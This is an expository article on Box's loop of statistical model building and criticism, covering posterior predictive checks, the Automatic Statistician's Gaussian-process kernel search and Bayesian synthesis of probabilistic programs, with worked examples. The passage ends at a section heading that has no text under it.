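# Automating Box's loop of model building and criticism with language models

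## What is Box's loop, and what does each turn of it involve?

In Box's loop, a statistician proposes a statistical model of some data, fits it, looks for what it gets wrong and revises it. The statistician then fits and checks the revised model, and continues this way until he or she judges the model good enough for the purpose at hand. A statistical model is a set of mathematical assumptions about the process that produced the data, including the role of chance. The loop is named after the British statistician George Box (1919–2013).

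For most of the loop's history, people carried out its steps themselves. Since 2024, researchers have built systems in which language models (AI systems that generate text and code) do some or all of the steps. For example, in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) used a language model both to propose models and to criticise them. How far to trust such a system's output depends on what each step can and cannot establish.

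### From Box and Hunter to Blei

The phrase "Box's loop" comes from the computer scientist David Blei. In *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat* (2014), Blei traced the idea to a series of papers by Box and colleagues, starting with one by Box and William Hunter in 1962. The papers were about experimental science, where an investigator designs an experiment, collects data, formulates a model, criticises it and uses the criticism to plan the next experiment.

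Box gave the idea a mathematical form in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). Statisticians at the time were divided between Bayesians, who assign probabilities to unknown quantities and update them as data arrive, and frequentists, who judge a procedure by how it would behave over many repetitions of the same study. In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, Box (1982) argued that a scientist needs both approaches, because an investigation alternates between estimation and criticism. In estimation, the scientist assumes the model and infers its unknown quantities, which Bayes' theorem handles completely. In criticism, the scientist checks whether that assumption is justified, and Box wanted to do this the frequentist way, by working out how unusual the data would be if the model were true. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation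 and Model Criticism*, described the investigator as alternately playing "model sponsor and model critic". Automated systems now often divide the work similarly, between a proposer that writes or revises models and a critic that looks for their failures.

Blei called his own version of the loop "an attempt at revival, really", and he widened it to cover engineering problems and data that did not come from designed experiments. Box's original relied on being able to run further experiments. In 1982 he complained about famous teaching datasets in which one expert finds three outliers while another transforms the data and finds only one. He advised taking both readings back to the scientists and choosing the next experiment to decide between them. An analyst with a single observational dataset cannot do this, and the system of Li and colleagues also starts from a fixed dataset.

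Blei also observed that the loop usually moved at the pace of a scientific community, with one group publishing a model and another later finding its faults and publishing a better one. He wanted tools that would let a single analyst work through a whole sequence of models. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes a longer version of the cycle, with separate stages for checking the prior assumptions, fixing failed computations and comparing several models. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues published a book of the same name in 2026.

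### The parts of a model

Suppose a help desk records how many calls it receives in each of fifty hours. The counts have a mean of 4 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 12. A common first model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. Its only unknown is the rate, λ.

The model needs two ingredients. The likelihood, p(y | λ), is the probability of the data y for a given rate. The prior, p(λ), expresses which rates are plausible before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, which expresses which rates are plausible afterwards:

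p(λ | y) = p(y | λ) p(λ) / p(y)

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data after averaging over the prior:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | λ) p(λ) dλ

Analysts use the marginal likelihood to compare models. It is low when a model's prior spreads over many parameter values that fit the data badly, so it penalises needless flexibility. The marginal likelihood is hard to compute for most interesting models.

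A fitted model yields predictions as well. The posterior predictive distribution gives the probability of new data, averaged over every rate in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y_new | y) = ∫ p(y_new | λ) p(λ | y) dλ

From this comes a second way to compare models, the held-out log score. The analyst removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, and records the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the missing one. Repeating this for each observation and adding up gives

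score = Σ log p(y_i | all the data except y_i)

or, divided by the number of observations, the average. Higher is better. Papers report the score under several names, among them ELPD and lppd, or NLPD when they reverse the sign. Taken literally the recipe requires one fit per observation, so analysts often remove the data in a few larger blocks instead. Blei preferred this kind of score to approximations of the marginal likelihood because it puts all fitting methods on the same footing. Two analysts who approximate the same posterior differently can compare their predictions directly, whereas their approximations to the marginal likelihood may carry biases of unknown size.

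### Models as programs, and how software fits them

A probabilistic program is a model written as code that general-purpose software can fit to data. Here is the help desk model in PyMC, an open-source library for the programming language Python:

```
with pm.Model():
    rate = pm.Exponential("rate", lam=0.2)
    pm.Poisson("calls", mu=rate, observed=counts)
    fit = pm.sample()
    simulated = pm.sample_posterior_predictive(fit)
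```

The second line sets the prior, an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 calls an hour. The third defines the likelihood, which ties the model to the recorded counts. The fourth fits the model, and the fifth simulates new datasets from the fitted model. Stan, the other system often used in this field, does the same job with its own modelling language.

Such software made models easier to revise. Van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018) recall in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* that most of the effort in a Bayesian analysis used to go into redesigning the model, and that each redesign often meant painfully implementing a new fitting algorithm. Now the analyst edits a line or two and runs the program again. This requires a language that can express both the initial model and its later revisions, which *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (2020)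 lists as its first requirement.

For the Poisson model, a textbook formula gives the posterior exactly. Most models have no such formula, so PyMC and Stan use a sampler, an algorithm that moves through the possible parameter values and visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The usual choice is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving in small steps over a landscape shaped by the posterior. The analyst runs the sampler several times from different starting points, and each run is called a chain.

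Samplers can fail without any obvious sign, so the software also computes diagnostics. R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation inside each chain. It is close to 1 when all the chains have explored the same region and larger when they have settled in different ones. A divergence occurs when the posterior curves too sharply for the step size, so that the simulated path strays from the true one. The sampler has then probably missed part of the posterior, and the estimates are biased. Stan's *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems* recommends running at least four chains and fully trusting a sample only when R-hat is below 1.01. It says that a threshold of 1.1 is often good enough early on, when the analyst may be about to discard the model anyway, but that even a few divergences need investigation before anyone relies on the final results.

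These diagnostics check the fitting. Sampling problems are sometimes a symptom of misspecification, a mismatch between the model's assumptions and the process that produced the data. But a badly misspecified model can also fit quickly with perfect diagnostics, as the Poisson model of the help desk does.

### Why the posterior cannot reveal a bad model

Box wrote in 1982 that the posterior "can supply no information about the adequacy of the model". A slightly extended version of one of his examples shows why. An investigator is about to run ten trials and holds a prior for the success rate that is centred on 0.2 and carries as much weight as twenty earlier trials. Three successes would be unremarkable, since the model gives that outcome a probability of about 0.17. Eight successes would have a probability of about 0.001, yet the posterior would still be an ordinary bell-shaped curve, centred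 on 0.4. The evidence that the prior and the data conflict is the low probability of the data under the model, which can't be seen in the shape of the posterior.

Box therefore compared the data with what the model predicts before fitting. Summarizing this comparison as a single probability can show that something is wrong with the model, but not what, so Bailey and Box recommended separate checks, each sensitive to one assumption. They tried these checks on an example with ten observations from a textbook by Morris DeGroot. Two checks on the prior found nothing unusual. They could not run a third, on whether the observations followed a normal distribution, because DeGroot had printed only their mean and variance.

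Predicting data from a model before fitting it is still a good way to test a prior. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks* does this for football scores, using a very wide prior that a standard textbook recommends as uninformative. The difference in goals was below 100 in only one of twenty simulated matches, and in another it was 29,889.

For criticising the fitted model, most analysts now follow a variant that the statistician Donald Rubin proposed in 1984, the posterior predictive check. If the model is a good description, Rubin reasoned, then a repeat of the study should produce data that resemble the original in the ways that matter. The check goes as follows:

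1. Choose a test statistic T, a number that anyone can compute from a dataset, such as its variance or its largest value.
2. Draw a parameter value from the posterior.
3. Simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one, using that parameter value, and compute T on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Find the share of simulated datasets in which T is at least as large as in the real data.

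The share estimates P(T(y_sim) ≥ T(y) | y). A value very close to 0 or 1 means that, as measured by T, the real data differ from what the fitted model tends to produce.

### Fifty counts, once round the loop

Fitting the Poisson model to the help desk data gives a posterior for the rate with mean 4.0 and standard deviation 0.28. This posterior is simple enough to sample without difficulty.

An analyst might first take the mean as the test statistic. The simulated datasets have means scattered around 4, about half of them above the real mean, so the model passes. It was almost certain to pass, because fitting set the rate to match the mean. A better statistic is the ratio of variance to mean, which is 1 for a Poisson distribution. Across simulated datasets of fifty counts, this ratio centres on 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.2 (the square root of 2/49). The real ratio is 12/4 = 3,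 about ten standard deviations higher. A few thousand simulations would almost certainly not produce a ratio that high. In a similar example in Stan's guide, the share of simulated datasets that reached the real value was 0.49 for the mean and exactly zero for the standard deviation.

The failure suggests a repair. The counts vary more than a constant rate allows, so perhaps the rate itself changes from hour to hour. The negative binomial distribution captures this with a second parameter, φ:

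variance = μ + μ²/φ

Here μ is the mean, and a small φ means the rate varies widely. With μ = 4 and φ = 2, the variance is 4 + 16/2 = 12, which matches the observed variance. The analyst replaces the Poisson line in the program with a negative binomial one and adds a prior for φ. Datasets simulated with these parameter values have ratios centred near 3, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, and the ratio in the real data now falls in the middle of that distribution. The held-out log score should improve too. If the negative binomial is the true process, its expected advantage is about 0.4 per count, so it gives a typical new count about one and a half times the probability that the Poisson model does.

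This second pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fitting adjusted φ to match the variance, so the ratio is now as easy a test as the mean was before. Stan's guide recommends test statistics that measure something other than the fit of a parameter. One candidate is the number of hours with no calls. Among fifty hours, the Poisson model predicts about one such hour and the negative binomial predicts between five and six. If there were actually fifteen, the revised model would fail too, and the analyst would repeat the loop.

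Real analyses take several turns of the loop. Blei describes one by Thomas Belin and Rubin, who studied response times on a psychological task in people with and without schizophrenia. Their test statistics were the largest and smallest variance among the people with schizophrenia, and the average variance within each person. They built four models of increasing complexity on the same data before settling on one to test on future data.

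### What is mechanical and what takes judgement

Much of this turn is automatic once someone has written the program. Software fits the model, computes the diagnostics, simulates the datasets and counts how many have a statistic larger than the observed one. According to Stan's guide, this count, unlike a visual comparison of plots, is easy to automate when an analyst has many models to fit.

A variance-to-mean ratio of 3 is not enough to choose a model. It could arise from a rate that drifts at random, a desk that is busy every morning, or single faults that each set off a burst of calls. The negative binomial treats the extra variation as unexplained. A model that included the hour of the day might explain most of it, and would lead to very different advice about when to add staff. We can't tell which explanation is right from the fifty counts without their times, but someone who knows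 the help desk might know quickly.

Choosing what to check takes the same kind of knowledge. As I read the example, this is the step where a modeler would most easily have accepted the Poisson model by mistake.

*Deep learning, model checking, AI, the no-homunculus principle, and the unitary nature of consciousness* (2016), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes finding misfit and improving the model in response as the step that seemed hardest to automate. According to the post, statisticians often find problems through open-ended exploration, comparing what they see with their long experience and knowledge of the subject. The post raises the possibility of a separate model-checking module that would make many kinds of predictions from a fitted model and compare them with a database.

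Deciding when to stop also takes judgement, and the checks give less help than their numerical form suggests. They use the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it, which tends to make them lenient. Even for a correct model, their p-values are generally not spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a cut-off such as 0.05 lacks its usual meaning. In his lecture notes *Posterior Predictive Checks*, Blei (2011) answered these objections by recommending held-out data and graphs. He advised against using the checks for hard decisions, such as rocket launches or drug approval.

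Some proposals for AI safety would rely on models this heavily. In one, called guaranteed-safe AI, developers would prove that an AI system behaves safely, using three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee therefore depends on the world model's accuracy. For example, if the help desk can handle ten calls an hour, a verifier using the Poisson model with a rate of 4 could correctly prove that overload occurs in no more than 0.3% of hours under that model. If calls actually follow the negative binomial model, overload occurs in 5.4% of hours.

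## How did the Automatic Statistician search for models?

The Automatic Statistician was a research project at the University of Cambridge that aimed to turn a raw dataset into a statistical model and a written explanation of it, with little human help. Its first systems, from 2013 and 2014, already proposed, fitted and compared models by themselves. They could do this without a language model because they proposed models in a restricted model language, a small language designed by experts in which every expression stood for a Gaussian process.

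### Gaussian processes and kernels

Suppose someone has measured a quantity at several times and wants to predict it at others. A straight-line model assumes a formula with two unknown numbers. A Gaussian process instead puts a probability distribution on the whole curve f. Its defining property is that the heights of the curve at any finite set of points jointly follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Such a distribution needs a mean for each point, which modellers usually set to zero, and a covariance for each pair of points. The function that supplies the covariances is the kernel:

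k(x, x′) = Cov[f(x), f(x′)]

The most common kernel, the squared exponential or SE, makes nearby heights similar:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ² sets how far the curve strays from its mean, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly it changes. Heights one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three length scales. Suppose σ is 1 and one exact measurement gives a height of 2. One length scale away, the model predicts 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Three length scales away, it predicts 0.02 with a standard deviation of almost 1, nearly the same as before the measurement. So an SE kernel is good at filling gaps between measurements but poor at forecasting far beyond them. A long forecast needs a kernel that correlates distant points, for example because a pattern repeats.

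For a fixed kernel, the marginal likelihood has an exact formula, in which the averaging runs over every possible curve:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log|K| − (N/2) log 2π

K is the table of covariances between the N data points. The first term encourages a good fit and the second limits the model's flexibility (Duvenaud, 2014, *Automatic Model Construction with Gaussian Processes*).

### Why sums and products of kernels are kernels

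A function of two points can serve as a kernel only if it never implies a negative variance. Any function that is the covariance of some random curve meets this condition automatically, which gives a short proof for both operations. Take two independent random curves, f₁ and f₂, with mean zero and kernels k₁ and k₂. Then:

Cov[f₁(x) + f₂(x), f₁(x′) + f₂(x′)] = k₁(x, x′) + k₂(x, x′)

Cov[f₁(x) f₂(x), f₁(x′) f₂(x′)] = k₁(x, x′) × k₂(x, x′)

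Because the curves are independent, the cross terms in the first line vanish and the expectation of the product in the second line splits into a product of expectations. Both right-hand sides are therefore covariances of random curves, which makes them valid kernels.

The sum of two Gaussian processes is also a Gaussian process, so a kernel with several added terms describes a curve with several added parts. The product of two Gaussian processes is not Gaussian, but the product of their kernels describes a Gaussian process with the same covariances as that product. In practice, addition works like "or" and multiplication like "and". Two points count as similar under k₁ × k₂ only if they are similar under both kernels. For example, under a periodic kernel with a one-year period, all Januaries are equally similar. If that kernel is multiplied by an SE kernel with a long length scale, this January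 is strongly correlated with the last one but only weakly with one decades ago.

### The grammar and the search

Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues (2013), in *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search*, built their language from four base kernels:

| Base kernel | Formula | Typical curves |
|---|---|---|
| SE (squared exponential) | σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²) | smooth, with one typical length scale |
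| PER (periodic) | σ² exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p) / ℓ²) | repeating exactly with period p |
| LIN (linear) | σ_b² + σ_v² (x − ℓ)(x′ − ℓ) | straight lines |
| RQ (rational quadratic) | σ² (1 + (x − x′)² / 2αℓ²)^(−α) | smooth, varying on several scales at once |

The search first tries each base kernel alone. It then takes the expression with the best score and applies three rules in every possible way:

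1. Replace any part S of the expression with S + B, where B is any base kernel.
2. Replace any part S with S × B.
3. Replace any base kernel with another.

From PER + RQ, for instance, these rules give 30 candidates, some of them equivalent. The search fits them all, keeps the best and repeats. Because it never goes back to a runner-up, it can miss a better model that it could have reached only by expanding one. In *The Automatic Statistician*, a review of the project, Steinruecken, Smith and colleagues (2019) accept this as long as the search finds a good, interpretable model in reasonable time. They also list alternatives, including sampling over kernel structures.

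Duvenaud and colleagues modelled the rules on what researchers do. Adding a kernel corresponds to finding a pattern in the residuals (what the current model leaves unexplained) and modelling it. Multiplying by SE corresponds to discovering that a pattern holds only locally. But the search has no step for criticising the current model, as a researcher does by looking at the residuals before deciding what to add. It tries every change the rules allow and keeps whichever scores best.

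To score a candidate, the software first finds the kernel parameters, such as periods and length scales, that maximise the marginal likelihood. This can go wrong, because a yearly cycle also repeats every two or three years and the optimiser may settle on one of those periods. The software therefore carries over the parameter values from the previous kernel and starts only the new ones at random. Comparing the resulting maxima directly would favour kernels with more parameters, so the search uses a penalised score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

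BIC = −2 log p(D | M) + |M| log N

Here |M| is the number of kernel parameters in model M, and p(D | M) is the marginal likelihood of the data D at the best parameter values. With 500 observations, each extra parameter has to raise the log marginal likelihood by more than 3.1 to outweigh the penalty. In *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (2014), Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues presented an extended system called ABCD, which also wrote reports in English. They saw overfitting when they searched without the penalty.

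In his thesis, Duvenaud called the assumptions behind BIC "clearly inappropriate" for these models. BIC treats the observations as independent once the parameters are known, while a Gaussian process models them as correlated. He chose BIC because it was simple, and it performed reasonably well. The search was also constrained by computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of data points. Doubling the length of a series therefore makes each fit take about eight times as long. Kim and Teh (2017), in *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician*, reduced this growth to the square of the number of data points.

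### A search on one series

Carbon dioxide levels recorded at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii rise over the years and oscillate with the seasons. Duvenaud and colleagues show the final result and the first three steps of the search on this series. The slides for a talk, *Automated Model Construction through Compositional Grammars* (Duvenaud, 2013), show the fourth step.

| Step | Best kernel | What changed |
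|---|---|---|
| 1 | RQ | a smooth curve, with a poor forecast |
| 2 | PER + RQ | adds a yearly cycle, and the forecast improves |
| 3 | SE × (PER + RQ) | lets the cycle drift, and the forecast becomes reasonable |
| 4 | SE + SE × (PER + RQ) | adds a separate smooth trend |
| Final | LIN × SE + SE × (PER + RQ) | lets the size of the trend's variation change over time |

Multiplying out the final kernel gives three parts. LIN × SE models the long-term rise, SE × PER models a yearly cycle whose shape changes slowly, and SE × RQ models medium-term deviations. The residuals show little obvious structure.

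Carl Rasmussen and Christopher Williams had spent four pages of their 2006 textbook building a kernel for the same series by hand. Their kernel also has a long-term trend, a drifting yearly cycle and medium-term irregularities. The match is encouraging, but the search had an advantage because its language already contained the kernels that the two experts had used to build theirs.

For a second series, monthly totals of international airline passengers, the search chose the combination SE × PER × LIN, a yearly cycle that grows in amplitude. Duvenaud says the team had never considered this combination. In ABCD's model of the series, a linear trend explains 85.4% of the variance, and adding the growing cycle raises the figure to 98.5%.

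Neither series has a known true kernel, so Duvenaud and colleagues also generated data from seven kernels and checked whether the search recovered them. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, they judged that the search found all the relevant structure in every case but one, and four of the seven expressions matched exactly. When signal and noise were equally strong, only one matched, and in another case the search added a periodic component that the true kernel lacked. When the noise was ten times as strong as the signal, none matched, and the search mostly chose simpler kernels. The test favoured the search, since every true kernel could be expressed in its language.

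### How well the models forecast

Duvenaud and colleagues trained several methods on the first 10% to 90% of the airline series and forecast the rest. The search had the lowest error at every training size. It also had the lowest error on all five datasets with several input variables, where the methods predicted randomly held-out points, but the margins were small. Its mean squared error was 0.082 on housing data, against 0.092 for the runner-up, and 0.315 against 0.316 on another dataset.

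Lloyd and colleagues ran a broader test on 13 real time series. They trained each method on the first 90% of a series, forecast the last 10%, and divided each method's error by the smallest error that any method achieved on that series, so the best possible value is 1. The medians and maxima below, for seven of their nine methods, are calculated from their published errors.

| Method | Median relative error | Largest relative error |
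|---|---|---|
| ABCD, full language | 1.07 | 3.10 |
| ABCD, restricted for interpretability | 1.45 | 4.00 |
| Spectral kernels (sums of SE × cosine) | 1.54 | 11.04 |
| Trend, cycle and noise (sums of SE and PER) | 1.80 | 3.12 |
| Eureqa (searches for an equation) | 2.23 | 493.30 |
| A single SE kernel | 2.85 | 32.21 |
| Linear regression | 3.19 | 28.76 |

All the competing methods except Eureqa used ABCD's search and score with a smaller language, so the comparison is good evidence that the richer language helped. It is weaker evidence that ABCD forecasts well in absolute terms. On four of the 13 series, the full version of ABCD had more than twice the error of the best method, and on one of those, unemployment, the best method was linear regression. Lloyd and colleagues also left out autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own recent values. These models are a standard forecasting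 tool, and Box co-wrote a classic textbook on them.

### Criticism arrives late

ABCD compared models with each other, but the best of them can still describe the data poorly. In 2015, Lloyd and Ghahramani proposed an automatic critic in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*.

An ordinary posterior predictive check requires someone to choose a test statistic. Lloyd and Ghahramani let the mathematics choose it. Take any function f, average it over points simulated from the fitted model, average it over the real points, and subtract. The maximum mean discrepancy is the largest difference that any function in a broad family F can produce:

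MMD = max over f in F of (E_model[f] − E_data[f])

A kernel defines the family. It measures the similarity between data points and is separate from the kernel of the model under test. The function that achieves the maximum, called the witness function, is proportional to

w(z) = average of k(z, simulated points) − average of k(z, real points)

This is the difference between two smoothed histograms. It is high where the model produces too many points and low where it produces too few, so it shows whether and where the model fails. Repeated simulation gives a p-value for the discrepancy.

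Lloyd and Ghahramani applied the test to the same 13 series, fitting each model to a random half of the data and testing it on the other half. After a correction for multiple tests, linear regression failed on 11 series and ABCD on four: internet traffic, radio, unemployment and wages. Lloyd and colleagues had earlier used the same split to compare the predictions of nine methods. On each of those four series, one of the two versions of ABCD had the lowest error, so predicting better than the other methods did not mean that a model fit the data well.

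The witness functions suggested what was wrong in two cases. The unemployment series has consistent outliers at certain dates, and the model fit them with a large Gaussian variance. The internet series seems to have a hard lower limit, which a Gaussian distribution cannot have. More searching would not have fixed either problem, because every expression in the language assumes Gaussian data.

The critic can also miss rare extremes. Lloyd and Ghahramani fitted a normal distribution to Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, ignoring two extreme outliers. Their test gave a p-value of about 0.5, although the model explained the outliers very badly, because the smooth kernel they used detects errors in the bulk of the data. They defend this insensitivity as a trade-off, since a test sensitive to every kind of discrepancy would have little power to detect any one of them.

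In the project's later design, the results of model checking went into the report for a person to read. They did not go back to the proposer, so the software never completed Box's loop.

### What the language left out

The designers chose Gaussian processes largely for convenience. Their kernels combine freely, and for a given kernel the predictions and the marginal likelihood have exact formulas. But this choice means the language cannot express many ordinary models. For example, it excludes the Poisson and negative binomial models of the help desk's calls, because those describe whole-number counts. Lloyd and colleagues also dropped the RQ kernel because it can mix long-term and short-term variation in a single component, which is hard to describe. Steinruecken and colleagues acknowledge that using only models that can be explained in simple words may reduce accuracy.

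The search could miss a pattern when its language lacked something important, as it did with a record of the sun's output since 1610. The record has an 11-year cycle that almost disappears between 1645 and 1715, a period astronomers call the Maunder minimum. Duvenaud and colleagues reported that no model in their language could represent this gap economically, and the search settled on PER × (SE + SE), which captured the cycle but not its interruption. Lloyd and colleagues then extended the language by hand with a changepoint operator, which switches from one kernel to another at a given time. The new search found a constant level from 1643 to 1716 and a 10.8-year cycle before and after.

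## How can a computer weigh whole programs by Bayes' rule?

The Automatic Statistician's search returned one kernel expression and discarded the rest, even when a runner-up had scored almost as well. Forecasts from that expression therefore ignored uncertainty about the structure. The alternative is to give every possible program a prior probability and update those probabilities with the data. In *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling*, Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2019) showed how to do this for restricted model languages and proved conditions under which it works.

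For a program E and data X, Bayes' theorem gives

P(E | X) = P(X | E) P(E) / Σ P(X | E′) P(E′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every program in the language. Most useful languages contain infinitely many, so no computer can try them all.

### A grammar as the prior

A grammar is a set of rules for building programs, and giving each rule a probability defines a prior over those programs. In a small language for time series, for example, every program starts as one empty slot. A slot becomes a linear kernel (LIN) with probability 0.3, a periodic kernel (PER) with probability 0.3, the sum of two new slots with probability 0.2, or their product with probability 0.2. The prior probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of the choices that build it. LIN has probability 0.3 and LIN + PER has 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018, so longer programs tend to have lower prior probability.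 The numbers inside a program, such as the length of a cycle, also have prior distributions.

Saad and colleagues prove that the posterior is well defined under three conditions:

1. The prior probabilities of all the programs sum to one. This can fail if a grammar branches too readily. In the small language a slot splits in two with probability 0.4. If that probability were 0.6, a third of all expansions would never finish, and the finite programs would share only two thirds of the probability.
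2. Under each program, the probabilities of all possible datasets sum to one. Otherwise a program could gain an advantage on every dataset at once, without predicting any of them better.
3. For any given dataset, the likelihood has a finite upper limit across all programs, and at least one program gives the data a positive likelihood. Together with the first condition, this keeps the denominator of Bayes' theorem finite and above zero.

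The third condition matters for Gaussian processes. A program whose curve passes through every data point with no noise would give the data an infinite probability density and so rank above every other program. The time series language prevents this by including a minimum amount of noise in every program. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.1, no program can give a single observation a density above 4.

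### Sampling over syntax trees

To approximate the posterior, the software runs a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each program depends only on the one before. It treats a program as a syntax tree. LIN + PER is a tree of three nodes, with the plus sign at the root and a kernel on each branch. One step of the chain goes as follows:

1. Pick a node at random.
2. Cut off that node with everything below it, and grow a replacement from the grammar.
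3. Accept the new program E′ with the probability below, and otherwise keep the old program E.

min(1, [P(X | E′) / P(X | E)] × [size of E / size of E′])

The infinite sum cancels out of this ratio. The prior cancels too, because the grammar proposes replacements in proportion to their prior probability. The sizes, counted in nodes, correct for a step being less likely to pick any particular node in a larger tree.

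Suppose the chain is at LIN and the step proposes a version of LIN + PER that makes the data 80 times as probable. The ratio is 80 × 1/3, which is greater than 1, so the chain always accepts the move. It would accept the reverse move with probability 3/80, or about 4%. Because it occasionally moves to a worse program, the chain can leave a poor choice, which the greedy search could not do.

The proof that the chain converges to the posterior needs three more conditions, this time on the steps:

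- If the current program is a draw from the posterior, the program after the next step must be one too. Without this property the chain could settle on some other distribution. The acceptance formula secures it.
- The chain must be able to get from any program to any program with positive posterior probability in a finite number of steps, or it could miss part of the language for ever. Picking the root replaces the whole program, so a single step is enough.
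- The chain must have some chance of staying where it is. A chain that always alternated between two groups of programs would give different answers at odd and even steps, however long it ran. Rejected proposals take care of this.

The theorem is about the limit of infinitely many steps. It doesn't give a sufficient number of steps for a particular dataset, so a real run can still stop too early.

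### Two languages and what to ask of them

The first of the two languages in the 2019 paper describes time series, with kernels much like the Automatic Statistician's and a changepoint operator. The second describes tables. A program in this language divides the columns into blocks, sorts the rows into clusters separately within each block, and gives every cluster a simple distribution for each column. Columns in different blocks are independent. Each column must appear in exactly one block, but the kind of grammar described above cannot enforce this because it expands each slot independently of the others. The language for tables therefore has its own prior and its own sampler.

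The probability of a given structure is the share of sampled programs that contain it. For the airline passenger series, Saad and colleagues (2019) found a periodic component in 95% of the programs and a changepoint in 22%. The greedy search could report only that its one chosen expression had a yearly cycle. The share depends on the programs' code rather than their behaviour, so a periodic kernel counts even if its amplitude is negligible. The 95% also depends on the grammar, which determines how often PER appears before the software has seen any data.

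In the language for tables, the probability that one column helps to predict another is estimated by how often the two fall in the same block. In a test on 16 relationships, this method got 14 right, while the Pearson correlation, which measures only straight-line association, got 8 right.

The forecasting test compared the synthesised programs with five baselines on seven time series. The baselines included ARIMA (a standard autoregressive method), Facebook's Prophet and a Gaussian process with a single SE kernel. The programs had the lowest error on five series but did poorly on one about wheat. The test partly fills a gap in the Automatic Statistician's evaluation, which had no autoregressive baseline, but seven series are too few to say much about forecasting in general.

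### Feeding in the data gradually

The chain is slow because each step refits a Gaussian process to the whole series, at a cost that grows with the cube of its length. Saad, Patton and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery*, replaced the single chain with a population of programs that sees the data a batch at a time:

1. Draw a set of programs from the prior and give them equal weights.
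2. Add a batch of observations. Multiply each program's weight by the probability it gives to the new batch, given the earlier ones.
3. If a few programs hold most of the weight, redraw the population in proportion to the weights. Good programs are then likely to appear several times and bad ones to disappear.
4. Improve each program with some Markov chain steps on the data so far, which can change both its structure and its numbers.
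5. Repeat from step 2 until no data remain.

Most of the exploring can happen while the dataset is small and each step takes little computation. If every batch doubles the amount of data, all the earlier rounds together take only about a seventh as much computation as the last one.

The 2023 system also has a new move that keeps an existing part of a program and wraps a larger expression around it, and a reverse move that unwraps it. Under the older rule, the chain could turn LIN into LIN + PER only by rebuilding the whole expression, which might lose LIN and would lose its fitted parameters.

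On eight time series, the older Markov chain usually reached forecast errors similar to the new method's, but could take 10 to 100 times as long. Greedy search matched the new method's accuracy on three series and was less accurate on five. On two of those five, its error after both 10 and 100 seconds was more than twice the new method's error after one second. Saad and colleagues (2023) point out that greedy search can never make an expression smaller.

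The larger test used 1,428 monthly economic series from the M3 forecasting competition, with forecasts from 1 to 18 months ahead. The method had the lowest overall error on all three measures, two for point forecasts and one for 95% intervals. The reported improvements were more than 14% for point forecasts and more than 6% for intervals. For the first four months of the forecasts, its lead over the next-best method was statistically significant on only one of the three measures. The method took 35 seconds per series on average, compared with 13 for automatic ARIMA and 415 for the slowest neural network.

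These margins are harder to interpret because Saad and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds and reported the lowest error. Someone making a real forecast could not know in advance which seed would do best. Reporting the lowest error favors methods whose results vary from run to run, including Saad and colleagues' own, over methods that give the same answer every time. Even so, these results are much stronger evidence than the Automatic Statistician's 13 series. Series of more than about 10,000 observations would need approximations.

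### Averaging or picking the winner

An invented example shows what a posterior over programs adds. An airline wants to forecast its passenger numbers, in thousands, for a month next summer. Only three programs from the small language matter, and each makes a forecast with a standard deviation of 5. The priors come from the grammar, and the marginal likelihoods are made up.

| Program | Prior | Marginal likelihood (× 10⁻⁵⁰) | Product | Posterior | Forecast |
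|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 10% | 100 |
| LIN + PER | 0.018 | 250 | 4.5 | 50% | 120 |
| LIN × PER | 0.018 | 200 | 3.6 | 40% | 140 |

To get the posterior column, we divide each product by the sum of the products, 9.0. The probability of a yearly cycle is 90%, but we can't tell from the data whether the cycle grows with the trend.

Using only the most probable program gives a forecast of 120. Averaging the three programs' forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, gives 0.1 × 100 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.4 × 140 = 126. The difference is larger for rare events. If the airline has seats for 135,000 passengers, the chance of running out is about 0.1% under the most probable program but 34% under the average, with almost all of that 34% coming from the second most probable program.

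These weights can depend heavily on the width of a parameter's prior, which the designers of a language may have chosen for convenience. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which making one parameter's prior 10 or 100 times wider divides a model's posterior probability by roughly the same factor. Such a change may hardly affect the model's predictions if the data determine the parameter well. But if it divided the marginal likelihood of LIN × PER by ten, that program's posterior probability would drop from 40% to 6%, and the averaged estimate of the airline's chance of running out of seats would drop from 34% to 5%.

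### When every program in the grammar is wrong

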